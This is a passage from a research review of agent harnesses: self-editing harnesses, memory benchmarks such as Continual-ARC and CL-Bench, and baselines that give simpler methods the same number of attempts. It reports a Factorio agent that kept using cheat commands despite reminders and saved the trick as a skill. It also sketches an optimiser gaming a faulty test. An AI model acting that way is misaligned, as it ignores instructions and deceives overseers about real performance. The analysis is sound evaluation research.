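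With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version that had only a written description completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The full version was even more efficient and also completed every level at a lower effort setting. A strong enough model can therefore work out these games using text notes and any short programs it chooses to write.

The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so its training data may include them. Both research teams hid the games' names, but a model might still recognise a game from the screen. Memorised solutions wouldn't by themselves explain the difference between 13.3% and 85.1%, because the weights were the same in both tests. A more serious problem is that people can tune a harness to the games they test it on. The benchmark's designers describe the public games as an easier demonstration set and keep other games private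 to test generalisation. Neither team has results on the private games.

People also supplied the method. NVIDIA's instructions contain no facts about any game, but they tell the agent to predict, compare and revise, so NOOA's score doesn't show that the model would have come up with this method itself. Rodionov's result with a written description answers much of this objection but not all, because the harness still asked the agent to explain each lost attempt and update its description before trying again.

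### Knowing when to change direction

When no program enforces the loop of trying, discarding and recording solutions, models seem worst at choosing what to try next, especially at abandoning an approach that gives acceptable results. GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button, Qwen kept farming the field called "Highest", and Claude spent 40 experiments on one type of network. By contrast, when the harness showed GPT-5-mini a list of known bugs, the model used it well.

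*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reaches a similar view from a much broader set of cases. It sorts the failures of research agents on 100 tasks into 45 patterns and concludes that the agents don't habitually check their results against the evidence or question their approach. A harness can partly make up for this. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) recommends detecting when progress has stalled and making the agent rethink the problem. For example, an agent that has edited the same function ten times to fix a failing test would have to reconsider why the test fails.

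### How much depends on the verifier

A program can detect a stall only if it can measure progress, so the loop needs a verifier, which is a check that doesn't rely on the model's own assessment. ARC-AGI-3 provides an unusually good one. Its games are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction proves that the agent has misunderstood something. Rodionov's checking software was useful, but even the agents without it saw the result of every move.

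Without a sound verifier, a search can fail completely. When Hogan and colleagues ran AlphaLab with the small model GPT-5.1-mini, the model got the scoring formula wrong and produced scores from zero to infinity. It ran 33 experiments and recorded the diagnosis in its playbook only when it had no budget left. In another campaign, GPT-5.2 found that the results table mixed full evaluations with quick trial runs, which could have ranked the experiments in the wrong order.

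A correct score can also mislead if it is noisy. AlphaLab tested 29 strategies for trading currencies, and 22 lost money. The best had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 4.2, compared with about 0.2 for simple methods. But that ratio came from only 40 trades, and if an agent tries enough worthless strategies, one will look good by luck. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest would have kept this one. GPT-5.2 marked the result as unreliable in its own report.

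## Harnesses that revise themselves

NOOA's agents followed a method that NVIDIA's engineers had written for them. An agent that could revise its own harness would need less help from people, and it could save what it learned as working code as well as notes. Several research teams built such systems in 2026 and reported large gains, but some of these gains shrink or disappear when the systems are compared with a simpler method that gets the same number of attempts.

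### How a harness changes

Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, set out the procedure formally. A model with frozen weights works inside a harness, Hₙ. After a task, an optimiser reads the record of what happened and proposes a new version, H′. The optimiser is usually the same model with different instructions. An evaluator then tests H′ and decides which version the agent will use next:

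Hₙ₊₁ = H′ if gain ≥ δ, losses ≤ B and H′ is valid

Hₙ₊₁ = Hₙ otherwise

The gain is how much better H′ does than Hₙ on test cases for the current task, and δ is the smallest gain that counts. To measure losses, the evaluator keeps a sample of old tasks and counts those that Hₙ solves but H′ fails. B is the maximum number of losses the developer will accept. A version is valid if it runs and follows the rules about output formats and tools. The optimiser has no access to the sample of old tasks, so it can't write their answers into the harness.

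Suppose the coding agent solves 12 of 20 new tasks with its current harness and 15 with the proposed one, a gain of 15 percentage points. On 80 old tasks, its total rises from 60 to 63, but it fails two tasks with the proposed harness that it solved with the current one. The evaluator counts two losses and rejects the change if B is 0 or 1. The five old tasks that the agent solves only with the proposed harness do not offset those losses.

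The optimiser can edit almost anything around the model:

| Part of the harness | A possible edit after Monday's failed build |
|---|---|
| Prompts | "Compare package versions with the last good build before you change any code" |
| Memories | The date library needs a newer compiler from version 4.2 onwards |
| Skills | A script that lists every package whose version has changed |
| Subagents | A second agent that reads build logs and reports the likely cause |
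| Control code | The harness runs the build after each package update and undoes the update if the build fails |

Any of these edits can break something that used to work. For example, a new memory may push an older one out of the search results. Kang and colleagues call this harness-level forgetting, by analogy with catastrophic forgetting in model weights. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) reports a similar loss when developer-supplied tools, skills or agents change over time.

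*HELIX* (2026) traces the idea of a program that rewrites itself to the much older Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. The later Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with benchmark tests and kept an archive of earlier versions. Testing can miss a harmful change because a sample of old tasks may not include the one that the change breaks.

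### How strict the evaluator should be

Kang and colleagues varied B while DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked through four text datasets in turn. Forgetting here is the drop from a dataset's best score to its final score, averaged over the earlier datasets.

| Old tasks a change may break | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 63.5% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 62.0% | 2.0 |
| No limit | 60.1% | 3.5 |

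A stricter limit reduced forgetting, but a limit of zero also blocked some useful changes. The best setting is hard to predict. With the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the same datasets, the agent scored 76.1% with no limit and 70.7% with a limit of zero. Both scores were higher than those of the model on its own (63.7%) and the best other memory system (68.9%).

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.1% with a fixed harness, 61.7% with a limit of zero and 63.0% with no limit. Kang and colleagues compare their result with a simple retrieval system that scored 55.6%, which they call the best baseline, but their table lists another memory system, MemRL, at 60.7%. Their lead over MemRL is about two points on 134 test episodes.

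### Searching through harness code

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to rewrite the harness, a single Python file that controls what to store, retrieve and show the model. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, reads the earlier versions and writes new ones. The system tests them and saves their code, scores and full logs in a folder. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

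One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs, so Claude Code searches the folder with ordinary tools such as grep. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. The researchers tested whether it needed the raw logs, using a task in which GPT-OSS-120B learns to sort texts into categories from labelled examples:

| What Claude Code could read | Median harness | Best harness |
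|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries of the logs | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and the logs themselves | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries added almost nothing to the scores. An optimiser diagnosing why a harness failed has the same difficulty as Liu's players, because whoever wrote the summary didn't know which details would matter. In one run, performance fell after Claude Code changed both the program's structure and its prompt. It inferred from the records that the prompt might be the cause, tested the structural changes separately, and then switched to a safer addition, which produced the best version of the run.

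The best harness for classifying texts scored 48.6% on test examples not used in the search, compared with 40.9% for an ACE playbook. It also needed less than a quarter as much context. Most of the gain came from one of the three datasets, in which the model predicts criminal charges. On nine other datasets not used in the search, the harness averaged 73.1% and ACE 70.2%, so some of the improvement generalised.

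For competition mathematics, Meta-Harness designed a way to look up similar solved problems. On 200 new problems, five models scored an average of 4.7 points higher with it than with no lookup, but only 1.3 points higher than with a standard keyword search. Lee, Nair and colleagues describe all five models as held out, although they had used one to choose the harness. Leaving that model out makes the average gain slightly larger, so the choice did not inflate the result.

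The evidence from programming is weaker. Meta-Harness scored 76.4% on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6, while Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-built harnesses it started from, scored 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. The search and the final test also used the same 89 tasks. The researchers checked the code for answers to particular tasks, but a harness can fit a benchmark too closely even if its code contains no such answers.

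### Edits during the work

Meta-Harness finishes its search before anyone uses the result. Continual Harness, which Seth Karten and others introduced earlier in 2026, lets an agent revise its harness in the middle of a task. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) notes that these revisions don't require resetting the agent. Prime Agent, the open-source harness that searches its own log, uses Continual Harness to manage four kinds of entry: instructions, facts, executable skills and descriptions of subagents.

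Karten and colleagues explain that in Prime Agent, the agent can request an edit directly, or a separate model call can review recent events and suggest one. The harness applies the edit between turns and records what triggered it and what it should achieve. It keeps every version, so a person or an agent can restore an earlier one. An edit applies to a single session unless someone asks to extend it to later ones, and no edit can change the base prompt.

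Kang and colleagues' evaluator tests a change before the agent uses it, whereas Prime Agent applies the change first and rolls it back if it turns out badly. This is faster, but rollback only works if someone notices the problem. In the factory-building game Factorio, an agent discovered commands that put resources directly into its machines. It used them despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved the trick as a reusable skill. An evaluator that checked only the game's score would probably have accepted this skill too.

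Prime Agent raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 95.5%. The 30% figure comes from published results, and Prime Agent also lets models run code and start subagents, so we can't tell how much the self-editing contributed. In another test, three models tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The differences in their final results between harnesses were small compared with the noise. Karten and colleagues say that models leave many of the harness's features unused because they were never trained to use them.

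### Streams of tasks that keep changing

A deployed agent gets new tasks in an order it doesn't choose, and the tasks change over time. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested harness editing under these conditions in *Adaptive Auto-Harness*. In their system, some agents analyse recent failures, others investigate the causes, and others build and check changes to the harness. These agents keep their research notes in a workspace that the agent doing the tasks never sees. Claude Opus 4.6 revised the harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the tasks.

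In one stream, Sonnet predicted the outcomes of betting markets and could decline to answer. The researchers also adapted Meta-Harness and Continual Harness to this test.

| Harness | Markets answered | Correct when it answered | Correct out of all markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31.5% | 70% | 22.2% |
| Meta-Harness (adapted) | 55.3% | 92% | 50.8% |
| Continual Harness (adapted) | 93.3% | 82% | 76.9% |
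| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 97.9% | 83% | 80.9% |
| Always following the market | 100% | 72% | 72.0% |

Much of the rise from 22.2% to 80.9% came from answering more often. If Sonnet with the fixed harness had answered as many markets and stayed 70% accurate, it would have scored about 69%. Simulated profits differed much less, at $881 for Adaptive Auto-Harness and $403 for the fixed harness, with overlapping margins of error. Some stored files may also have contained answers that the agents should not yet have had, and Liu, Shi and colleagues could not determine whether this affected the scores.

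In the second stream, agents solved computer security challenges, where they could not improve as easily by answering more often. Sonnet solved 37.2% with a fixed harness, 41.0% with the adapted Meta-Harness, 46.4% with the adapted Continual Harness and 50.2% with Adaptive Auto-Harness. The margins of error for the three revised harnesses overlap.

The harness's stored instructions got longer in all 16 runs, but four runs did worse overall than the fixed harness. One system, adapted from SkillOS, went from 19.6 points ahead of the fixed harness on the betting markets to 20.7 points behind as its instructions doubled in length. By then it answered only 3.5% of the markets. Another system started slightly behind on the security challenges and finished 23 points ahead.

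Liu, Shi and colleagues also froze some harnesses partway through and compared them with harnesses that the system kept revising. The frozen ones fell further behind as the new tasks became less like the old ones. Continued editing may therefore be useful partly because it prevents decline, much as an agent has to correct its note about the date library when the compiler changes.

### Several rounds on one task

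*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu et al., 2026) uses a much simpler method. Its harness is text added to the prompt that describes a team of subagents, what each one does and what it must report to the others. The agent completes a task with this text, and another model judges whether the result is better than the previous round's. An optimiser then rewrites the text based on the history of these judgements.

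The test used 30 machine-learning research tasks that a model had written from job advertisements. After two rounds of revision, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting beat the same model at its maximum setting in 20 of 30 comparisons. A fair coin tossed 30 times would land heads at least 20 times about 5% of the time, so this result alone is moderate evidence, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed the same pattern. With Opus 4.8, the revised harness also cost up to 60% less than Anthropic's built-in way of running many subagents. That saving seems to count only the final run, although the agent had already done the whole task twice to revise the harness.

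The improvement applies to one task at a time, since each of the 30 tasks ended up with its own text. Lee, Xu and colleagues did not use the revised texts on new tasks in this comparison. The judges in the final comparison also applied the same criteria that guided the revisions, so the revisions may partly have fitted the harness to the judges' preferences.

### Writing a good edit and benefiting from it

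When an edited harness raises a score, the gain may be due to the model that wrote the edit or the model that used it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by having seven models write updates and six models solve tasks with them.

The quality of the updates depended little on the capability of the model that wrote them. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers' updates differed by at most 3.1 points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. For one database task, both models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and Opus, which had failed the task without a skill, solved it with either one.

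The models differed more in how much they gained from updates. The table shows each model's original score and its gain in points with the best of three update writers. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, MCP-Atlas tests the use of outside tools, and SkillsBench covers a mixture of subjects.

| Model solving the tasks | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Verified | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
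| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% (+1.0) | 3.6% (+4.4) | 0.0% (+5.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% (+4.3) | 20.7% (+19.3) | 4.7% (+1.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% (+7.0) | 26.2% (+15.8) | 0.0% (+7.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% (+3.6) | 66.0% (+2.4) | 5.8% (+15.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% (+3.2) | 73.2% (+2.8) | 24.4% (+3.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.0% (+3.6) | 74.2% (+2.6) | 25.6% (+5.8) |

Lin, Wu and colleagues conclude that mid-range models benefit most. This fits the first two benchmarks but not SkillsBench, where the weak Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus and the larger Qwen3-235B gained least. Each gain also comes from the best of three writers, so it looks somewhat bigger than a typical gain.

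Weak models often failed to use what the harness offered. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, and an AI judge found that it followed the skill in 14% of those. For Opus, the figures were 96% and 76%. Qwen3-32B's score for following the instructions also fell from 0.52 just after it loaded a skill to 0.13 at the end.

Lin, Wu and colleagues therefore advise developers to spend money on the model that does the tasks rather than the one that edits the harness. Other results make this advice less certain. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B scored 35.1% with its own updates and 45.8% with updates written by the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and it took no longer to answer. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) reports that newer models generally improve harnesses more. Even the gap of up to 3.1 points that Lin, Wu and colleagues found is large compared with the average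 gains, which were often only a few points.

### When a failed score teaches the wrong lesson

All these systems learn from scores, which can be wrong. In the Carnegie Mellon thesis *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) studied agents that attempt each task only once. ACE playbooks had helped on AppWorld, where tasks resemble each other. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark, Hu found no consistent improvement over agents that didn't adapt.

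To find out why, Hu built an automated procedure for checking failures against the benchmark's files and the agents' logs, and used it on 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had faults in the benchmark. In 35 of them, the evidence showed that the agent had also made a mistake. Because of this selection, the results don't show how common faults are in Toolathlon as a whole.

A faulty test could easily mislead an optimiser. Suppose a coding agent produces a correct report, but the test checks for a file name that wasn't in the request. The agent sees only that it failed, so the optimiser might conclude that the calculations were wrong and add a rule to do them differently. The evaluator might reject that rule because it broke old tasks, but it would accept a rule to use the file name the test checks for, which would raise the score without making the agent better at writing reports.

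### Whether extra attempts would do as well

An optimiser that tests 20 versions of a harness on a task also makes 20 attempts at the task. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently, and a test picks out any success, then after K attempts it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.3 and K = 5, this is 83%, even though the agent learns nothing. A fair comparison therefore has to give the simpler method the same number of attempts.

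Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of TerminalBench-2. They gave every method five attempts per task, and the table shows the average for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column of results, the model had to judge its own work. In the second, it had the real tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

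| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Revising the harness never beat the best simple method. When the researchers counted only single attempts, the shared harness raised the score from 67.6% to 69.7%, so most of its apparent gain came from trying five times.

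This comparison puts the shared harness at a disadvantage in one respect. Revising it for 89 tasks takes 445 attempts, but afterwards the agent needs one attempt per task, while a method that relies on repetition needs five. If the revised harness worked equally well on new tasks, then after about 111 new tasks it would have required fewer attempts in total, including those used for revision.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore checked whether revising the harness helped on new tasks. They revised it on 45 tasks, chose the best version with 10 others, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% with both the original and the revised harness. Each task is worth about three points in this test, so the test could have missed a small gain. They also ran only five rounds of revision, far fewer than the 20 that Meta-Harness typically runs.

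Results on new cases can be better when the search covers enough variety. In *HYPERHARNESS*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Sol to improve a program that writes a personal harness from a user's history. They then froze the program and tested it on new users. It scored highest in seven of nine comparisons, which included harnesses that Meta-Harness had optimised with task scores.

Researchers also need to repeat the whole search, because chance can make a harness look good. If luck moves a harness's score by about three points from one run to the next, and someone tries 60 equally good harnesses once each, the highest score will on average be about seven points too high. The search can also go well or badly, as it did when Pham and colleagues built three AppWorld playbooks from the same tasks. Liu, Shi and colleagues ran each of their systems once per stream, so their margins of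 error don't include this kind of luck.

Revising the harness did help in unfamiliar games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents edit a harness called VISTA while they played, with the same limit of 2,000 actions for every version:

| What the agent could edit | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3% | 21.1% |
| Memory | 59.3% | 25.9% |
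| Memory, skills, tools and other harness code | 77.5% | 38.2% |

The agents wrote small programs, such as one that compares two screens and another that marks routes. For both models, being able to write such tools helped more than being able to write notes. Results for individual games varied a lot, and GPT-5.6 Terra did worse on a few with the full set of edits. On five longer strategy and simulation games, played for 12 hours, revising the harness raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

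Games suit this approach because they provide constant feedback on progress and their rules are new to the model. Terminal-Bench tasks need little more than a command line, so there may not be much in the harness to improve. But each game harness was used for only one game, and the researchers did not test whether its tools helped in another.

### Better scores, self-improvement and compounding

The claim that a good harness raises a model's score is the best supported of three claims about harnesses that people often treat as one. Lee, Nair and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on TerminalBench-2 in Claude Code and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, both built by people. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores ranged from 13.9% to 35.5% across hand-built harnesses.

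The claim that an agent can improve its own harness is stronger. The games provide the best evidence for it, since the same model played and wrote the tools, and every version was compared using the same number of actions. Meta-Harness is less direct evidence because, when it improved text classification, Claude wrote the harness, much as a skilled engineer might, and GPT-OSS-120B used it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a single model to do both jobs, so it doesn't rely on an outside model.

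The claim that such improvement compounds is even stronger, because each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a system revising its own components and then using them to make further changes, whereas a fixed loop can update an agent many times without changing how it makes the updates. By that standard, the method of Lee, Xu and colleagues is a fixed loop despite its name, because the optimiser's instructions stay the same.

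A steadily rising score isn't enough to show that improvements compound, since a fixed loop can produce one too. A more informative test would be to give the same logs to an optimiser with its original harness and to one with an improved harness, then compare their edits. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a system that could support this test, because what it learns from one task also updates the optimiser's own harness.

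In a similar experiment, Hu let the model that edits an ACE playbook keep its own notes on how to edit. Neither of the two versions tested reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the version with notes produced a much longer playbook and did worse.

Liu, Shi and colleagues provide weaker evidence in the other direction. Their agents keep research notes from one revision to the next, and in every stream the version meant to work without these notes was among those that fell furthest behind the full system. But the researchers could not confirm that they had fully removed the notes. The advantage also did not grow steadily, since the share of tasks on which Sonnet made a real attempt with the revised harness but not with the fixed one peaked early in the streams and then declined.

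## Tests of whether harness memory produces learning

An agent's score may rise over a series of tasks because it learned from the earlier ones or because the later ones are easier. Several teams built benchmarks in 2026 to tell these explanations apart. In most of their results, memory helps on familiar tasks, though often no more than keeping the raw material would. It seldom helps on new tasks.

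### What a test has to include

In most benchmarks, the tasks are mostly unrelated, so an agent can't learn much from one that would help with the next. When a new agent scores higher, it usually has a better model. Many memory benchmarks connect the tasks, but they mostly measure recall of earlier conversations.

To test for learning, researchers need to repeat tasks with new inputs. If the inputs stay the same, an agent that saved the answer does as well as one that worked out the method. To test for generalisation, researchers also need to include some tasks at the end that the agent has never seen.

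Finally, they need a reset baseline, which is Lorica's comparison with an identical agent whose memory is wiped before each task. The benefit of memory on a task is

gain = score with memory − score after a reset

A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out.

A positive gain doesn't show why the memory helped. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends two more comparisons. Comparing the agent with one that has its whole history in context shows whether organised notes are better than the raw text, and comparing it with one that has a fixed set of documents shows whether the memory needs to keep growing. Any extra text in a prompt can also change how a model behaves, so *AhaBench* (2026) tests the rules that agents extract from experience against irrelevant text and shuffled text of the same length.

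### How Continual-ARC works

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a test with returning tasks, a reset baseline and unseen tasks. The test uses the same kind of coloured-grid puzzles as the experiments on faulty memories. Each task is a rule, such as "draw diagonal lines from every coloured cell", and each instance is a grid to apply it to. A program generates the grids, so the agent never gets the same one twice.

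Each of the 25 tasks comes up eight times, for a total of 200 instances. A task appears a few times, drops out and returns later. Half of the gaps between visits are five instances or shorter, but the longest is 141.

The agent sees a code that identifies the task and a grid, but no examples of the rule. It can do two things:

- Submit an answer. It learns only whether the answer is right, and each wrong answer costs 1.
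- Request a demonstration, which is another grid with its correct output. Each one costs 1.

An agent can give up to eight wrong answers and request up to eight demonstrations on each instance. If it never finds the right answer, the instance counts as using the whole budget of 16. Every instance starts in a new conversation, so the agent remembers only what it or its harness has saved.

The researchers measure the share learned, L, over the 200 instances:

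L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

Here U is the average share of the budget that the agent uses, and U₀ is the average share it uses when its memory is wiped before every instance. U* is the average share it would use with perfect memory, using as much of the budget as the wiped agent on its first visit to each task and none on later visits.

Suppose a task comes up four times and the wiped agent pays 4 each time, or 16 in total. With perfect memory it would pay 4 once. An agent with notes pays 4, 3, 1 and 2, or 10 in total, so

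L = (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5

and the agent has learned half of what it could have. (Using total costs instead of average shares doesn't change the result.) An agent that learns nothing scores 0, and one whose notes mislead it scores below 0.

In the reset baseline, models kept nothing between instances and used 3 to 16 percentage points more of their budget on returning tasks than on first visits, presumably because the later grids happened to be harder. Without this baseline, an agent that had learned a little could have appeared to get worse.

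After the 200 instances, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give it two tests of 100 instances each. One has four new grids for each of the 25 familiar tasks, and the other has 100 tasks the agent has never met. On each test, they measure the share of the cost that the agent saves compared with its wiped copy:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

### Less useful than saving the examples

Lenton and colleagues compared harnesses with two simpler programs. The first is a cache, which saves every demonstration the model has paid for and shows it again for free when the task returns. The second, a program library, also has the model write a program for each task. If the program reproduces all the demonstrations, the library saves it and runs it first the next time the task appears.

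The table shows the share saved on the two final tests. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model, and GLM-5.3 Flash is a stronger one.

| Method | Qwen, familiar tasks | Qwen, unseen tasks | GLM, familiar tasks | GLM, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache of demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Prime Agent as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
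| Prime Agent, with instructions to save programs | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Prime Agent, with trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

GLM's figures for Prime Agent as shipped are averages of three runs. Over the same runs, the cache saved about twice as much on familiar tasks. The saving of 0.08 on unseen tasks is probably real (95% interval 0.03 to 0.12), but it is so small that the researchers needed dozens of repeats to detect it. The other savings on unseen tasks from notes, programs or cached demonstrations could be due to chance.

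The researchers also tested GPT-6 Luna in Prime Agent and two other publicly available harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw. At high reasoning effort, none of the three harnesses as shipped saved a measurable amount on familiar tasks, while the cache saved 0.51. When the researchers asked the agents after every instance to store anything that might help later, Prime Agent saved 0.42. Hermes-agent saved 0.18 and openclaw 0.07, but both results could be due to chance.

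More specific instructions worked in all three harnesses. The researchers told the agent to write a program for each task, check it against the demonstrations, store it, and look for it when the task returned. GPT-6 Luna then saved between 0.62 and 0.72 on familiar tasks, close to the program library's 0.73. So the harnesses could store what the agent needed, but the method came from people who knew how the test worked, not from the agents themselves.

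### Where the lessons got lost

The agents' logs and saved files show that each harness failed at a different point in the cycle of noticing information, writing it down, storing it, finding it again and applying it.

With GLM, Prime Agent failed mainly at finding. GLM saved 106 memories, including a rule in words for every task, but the harness showed at most six of them at the start of an instance and chose them before it knew which task was coming. GLM returned 154 times to a task it already had a note about, and the harness showed that note 40 times:

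| | Returns | Solved | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant note shown | 40 | 40 | 10.6% |
| Relevant note not shown | 114 | 108 | 23.7% |

The wiped agent used 24.7% of its budget on returning tasks, about the same as when the note was missing. Notes in plain words seem to have cut GLM's budget use by more than half when it saw them. The harness didn't choose the notes at random, though, so some of the difference may be due to easier tasks. GLM could also search its memory, but did so on only 43 of the 154 returns.

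In 600 sessions in Prime Agent, GPT-6 Luna saved nothing for later sessions. An entry lasts beyond its session only if the agent marks it as global, and the agent never did this, although the harness's instructions explained the option.

Hermes-agent loaded stored skills on 524 of 525 returns, but these were mostly general advice about how to approach puzzles, and its costs were about the same as without them. Openclaw promoted a memory to the file loaded in every session only after the agent had found that memory in several different searches, and no memory ever qualified. When the researchers asked Openclaw to save notes, it wrote between 47 and 84 per run but hardly ever opened the relevant one on a later visit.

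None of the three harnesses saved the actual demonstrations. Their agents bought 2.3 to 3.9 demonstrations per instance, while a model with the cache bought 1.4 to 2.6.

The test setup may have caused some of these failures. A configuration error stopped some of Prime Agent's built-in skills from loading, including one for reviewing its memory, and openclaw's memory search didn't work in the original runs. Lenton and colleagues later repeated parts of the test with these features working and found no clear improvement.

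### The same teacher, through notes or training

The researchers also trained Qwen's weights, using GLM as a teacher. Qwen played in Prime Agent, and for each situation it reached, GLM wrote what it would have done and why. Between instances, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights to imitate those replies. With this method, called DAgger, the student gets corrections for its own mistakes instead of only seeing examples from an expert that never makes them.

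On unseen tasks, the trained Qwen saved 0.29 and solved between 47 and 52 of the 100, depending on the run, while the untrained model solved between 13 and 26. Part of this improvement came from writing actions that the harness could read, which the untrained Qwen often failed to do. It did better without the harness, solving about 31. GLM had also read a page of advice on how to play, and when the researchers gave the untrained Qwen the same page, it solved between 22 and 33. The trained model did clearly better than the untrained one did under either of these conditions, so it had also learned something about solving the puzzles.

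To compare training with notes, the researchers had GLM play all 200 instances and save notes and programs for Qwen. They delivered them in three ways:

| What Qwen received from GLM | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and programs to look up in the harness | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| All 71 saved files in every prompt (89,000 tokens) | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| A letter with whatever GLM thought would help most | 0.25 | −0.05 |
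| Training on GLM's replies | 0.57 | 0.29 |

With every file in its context, Qwen remembered familiar tasks about as well as the trained model did, but it got no better at new ones. We should expect this, because the files were mostly programs and demonstrations for particular tasks. The letter is a better test of whether words can teach a general skill, because the researchers told GLM to include advice for tasks it had never seen. The letter didn't help with those tasks either. This test is fairly close to Patel's saxophone lesson, with an expert writing instructions for a beginner, and the result supports his view for a small model that is bad at the task.

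But the two methods conveyed different amounts of information. Qwen trained on 21,047 replies containing 21.3 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as the files and far more than would fit in its context window. GLM could have written up to 131,072 tokens in its letter but stopped at 1,784. The experiment shows that these notes didn't generalise, but a better writer or a longer letter might have worked better.

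A separate experiment tested whether general tools would help. The rules of all the familiar tasks combine small functions from one library, such as filling cells or moving objects, and much of this library should also be useful on the unseen tasks. The researchers gave GLM the functions behind the familiar tasks, already written and tested, but this did not measurably reduce its costs. GLM used the functions in fewer than one in ten instances. It also still needed demonstrations to find out each new rule, and these made up most of its costs.

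Training took 85 hours and cost about $1,250, including GLM's replies but not running Qwen. When Qwen learned from two users with different tasks, its saving on unseen tasks rose to 0.40. With four users it was 0.39, but it reached 0.46 when the researchers retrained the model more thoroughly on the same data. Two attempts to train Qwen by other methods did not work reliably.

Most of these results come from small or cheap models on the easiest of the benchmark's three puzzle sets. The training method also needs a stronger teacher model whose reasoning the student model has access to, so a developer couldn't use it to improve the best model available. Saved programs work unusually well for grid puzzles, and the agent can always identify its current task, which makes finding the right note easier than in most jobs. The researchers work at Unify, a company that builds agent systems, although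 none of the three harnesses is its product.

### Six kinds of work

Continual-ARC's puzzles are artificial by design. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, or CL-Bench, used tasks closer to real work and had experts in each field review them. (Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes an unrelated test with almost the same name, from Tencent and Fudan University, of whether models can use new knowledge given in their context.) CL-Bench has 301 instances:

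- 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, whose tables change halfway through
- 19 bug fixes in two software projects
- 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits
- 90 radio scans, from which the agent has to map the channels in use
- 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture company
- 20 sets of survival estimates for a fictional disease, based on five studies

In each group, the agent can discover something that helps with later instances. In the database, for example, prices for electronics are in cents while other prices are in dollars. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries to answer later questions, and using fewer queries raises its score.

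Asawa and colleagues divide the gain from memory by the most the agent could have gained:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score after a reset) / (maximum score − score after a reset)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a normalised gain of 15/60, or 25%, which is about what the best system achieved.

| Model | Memory | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
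| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full conversation | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full conversation | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves them | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
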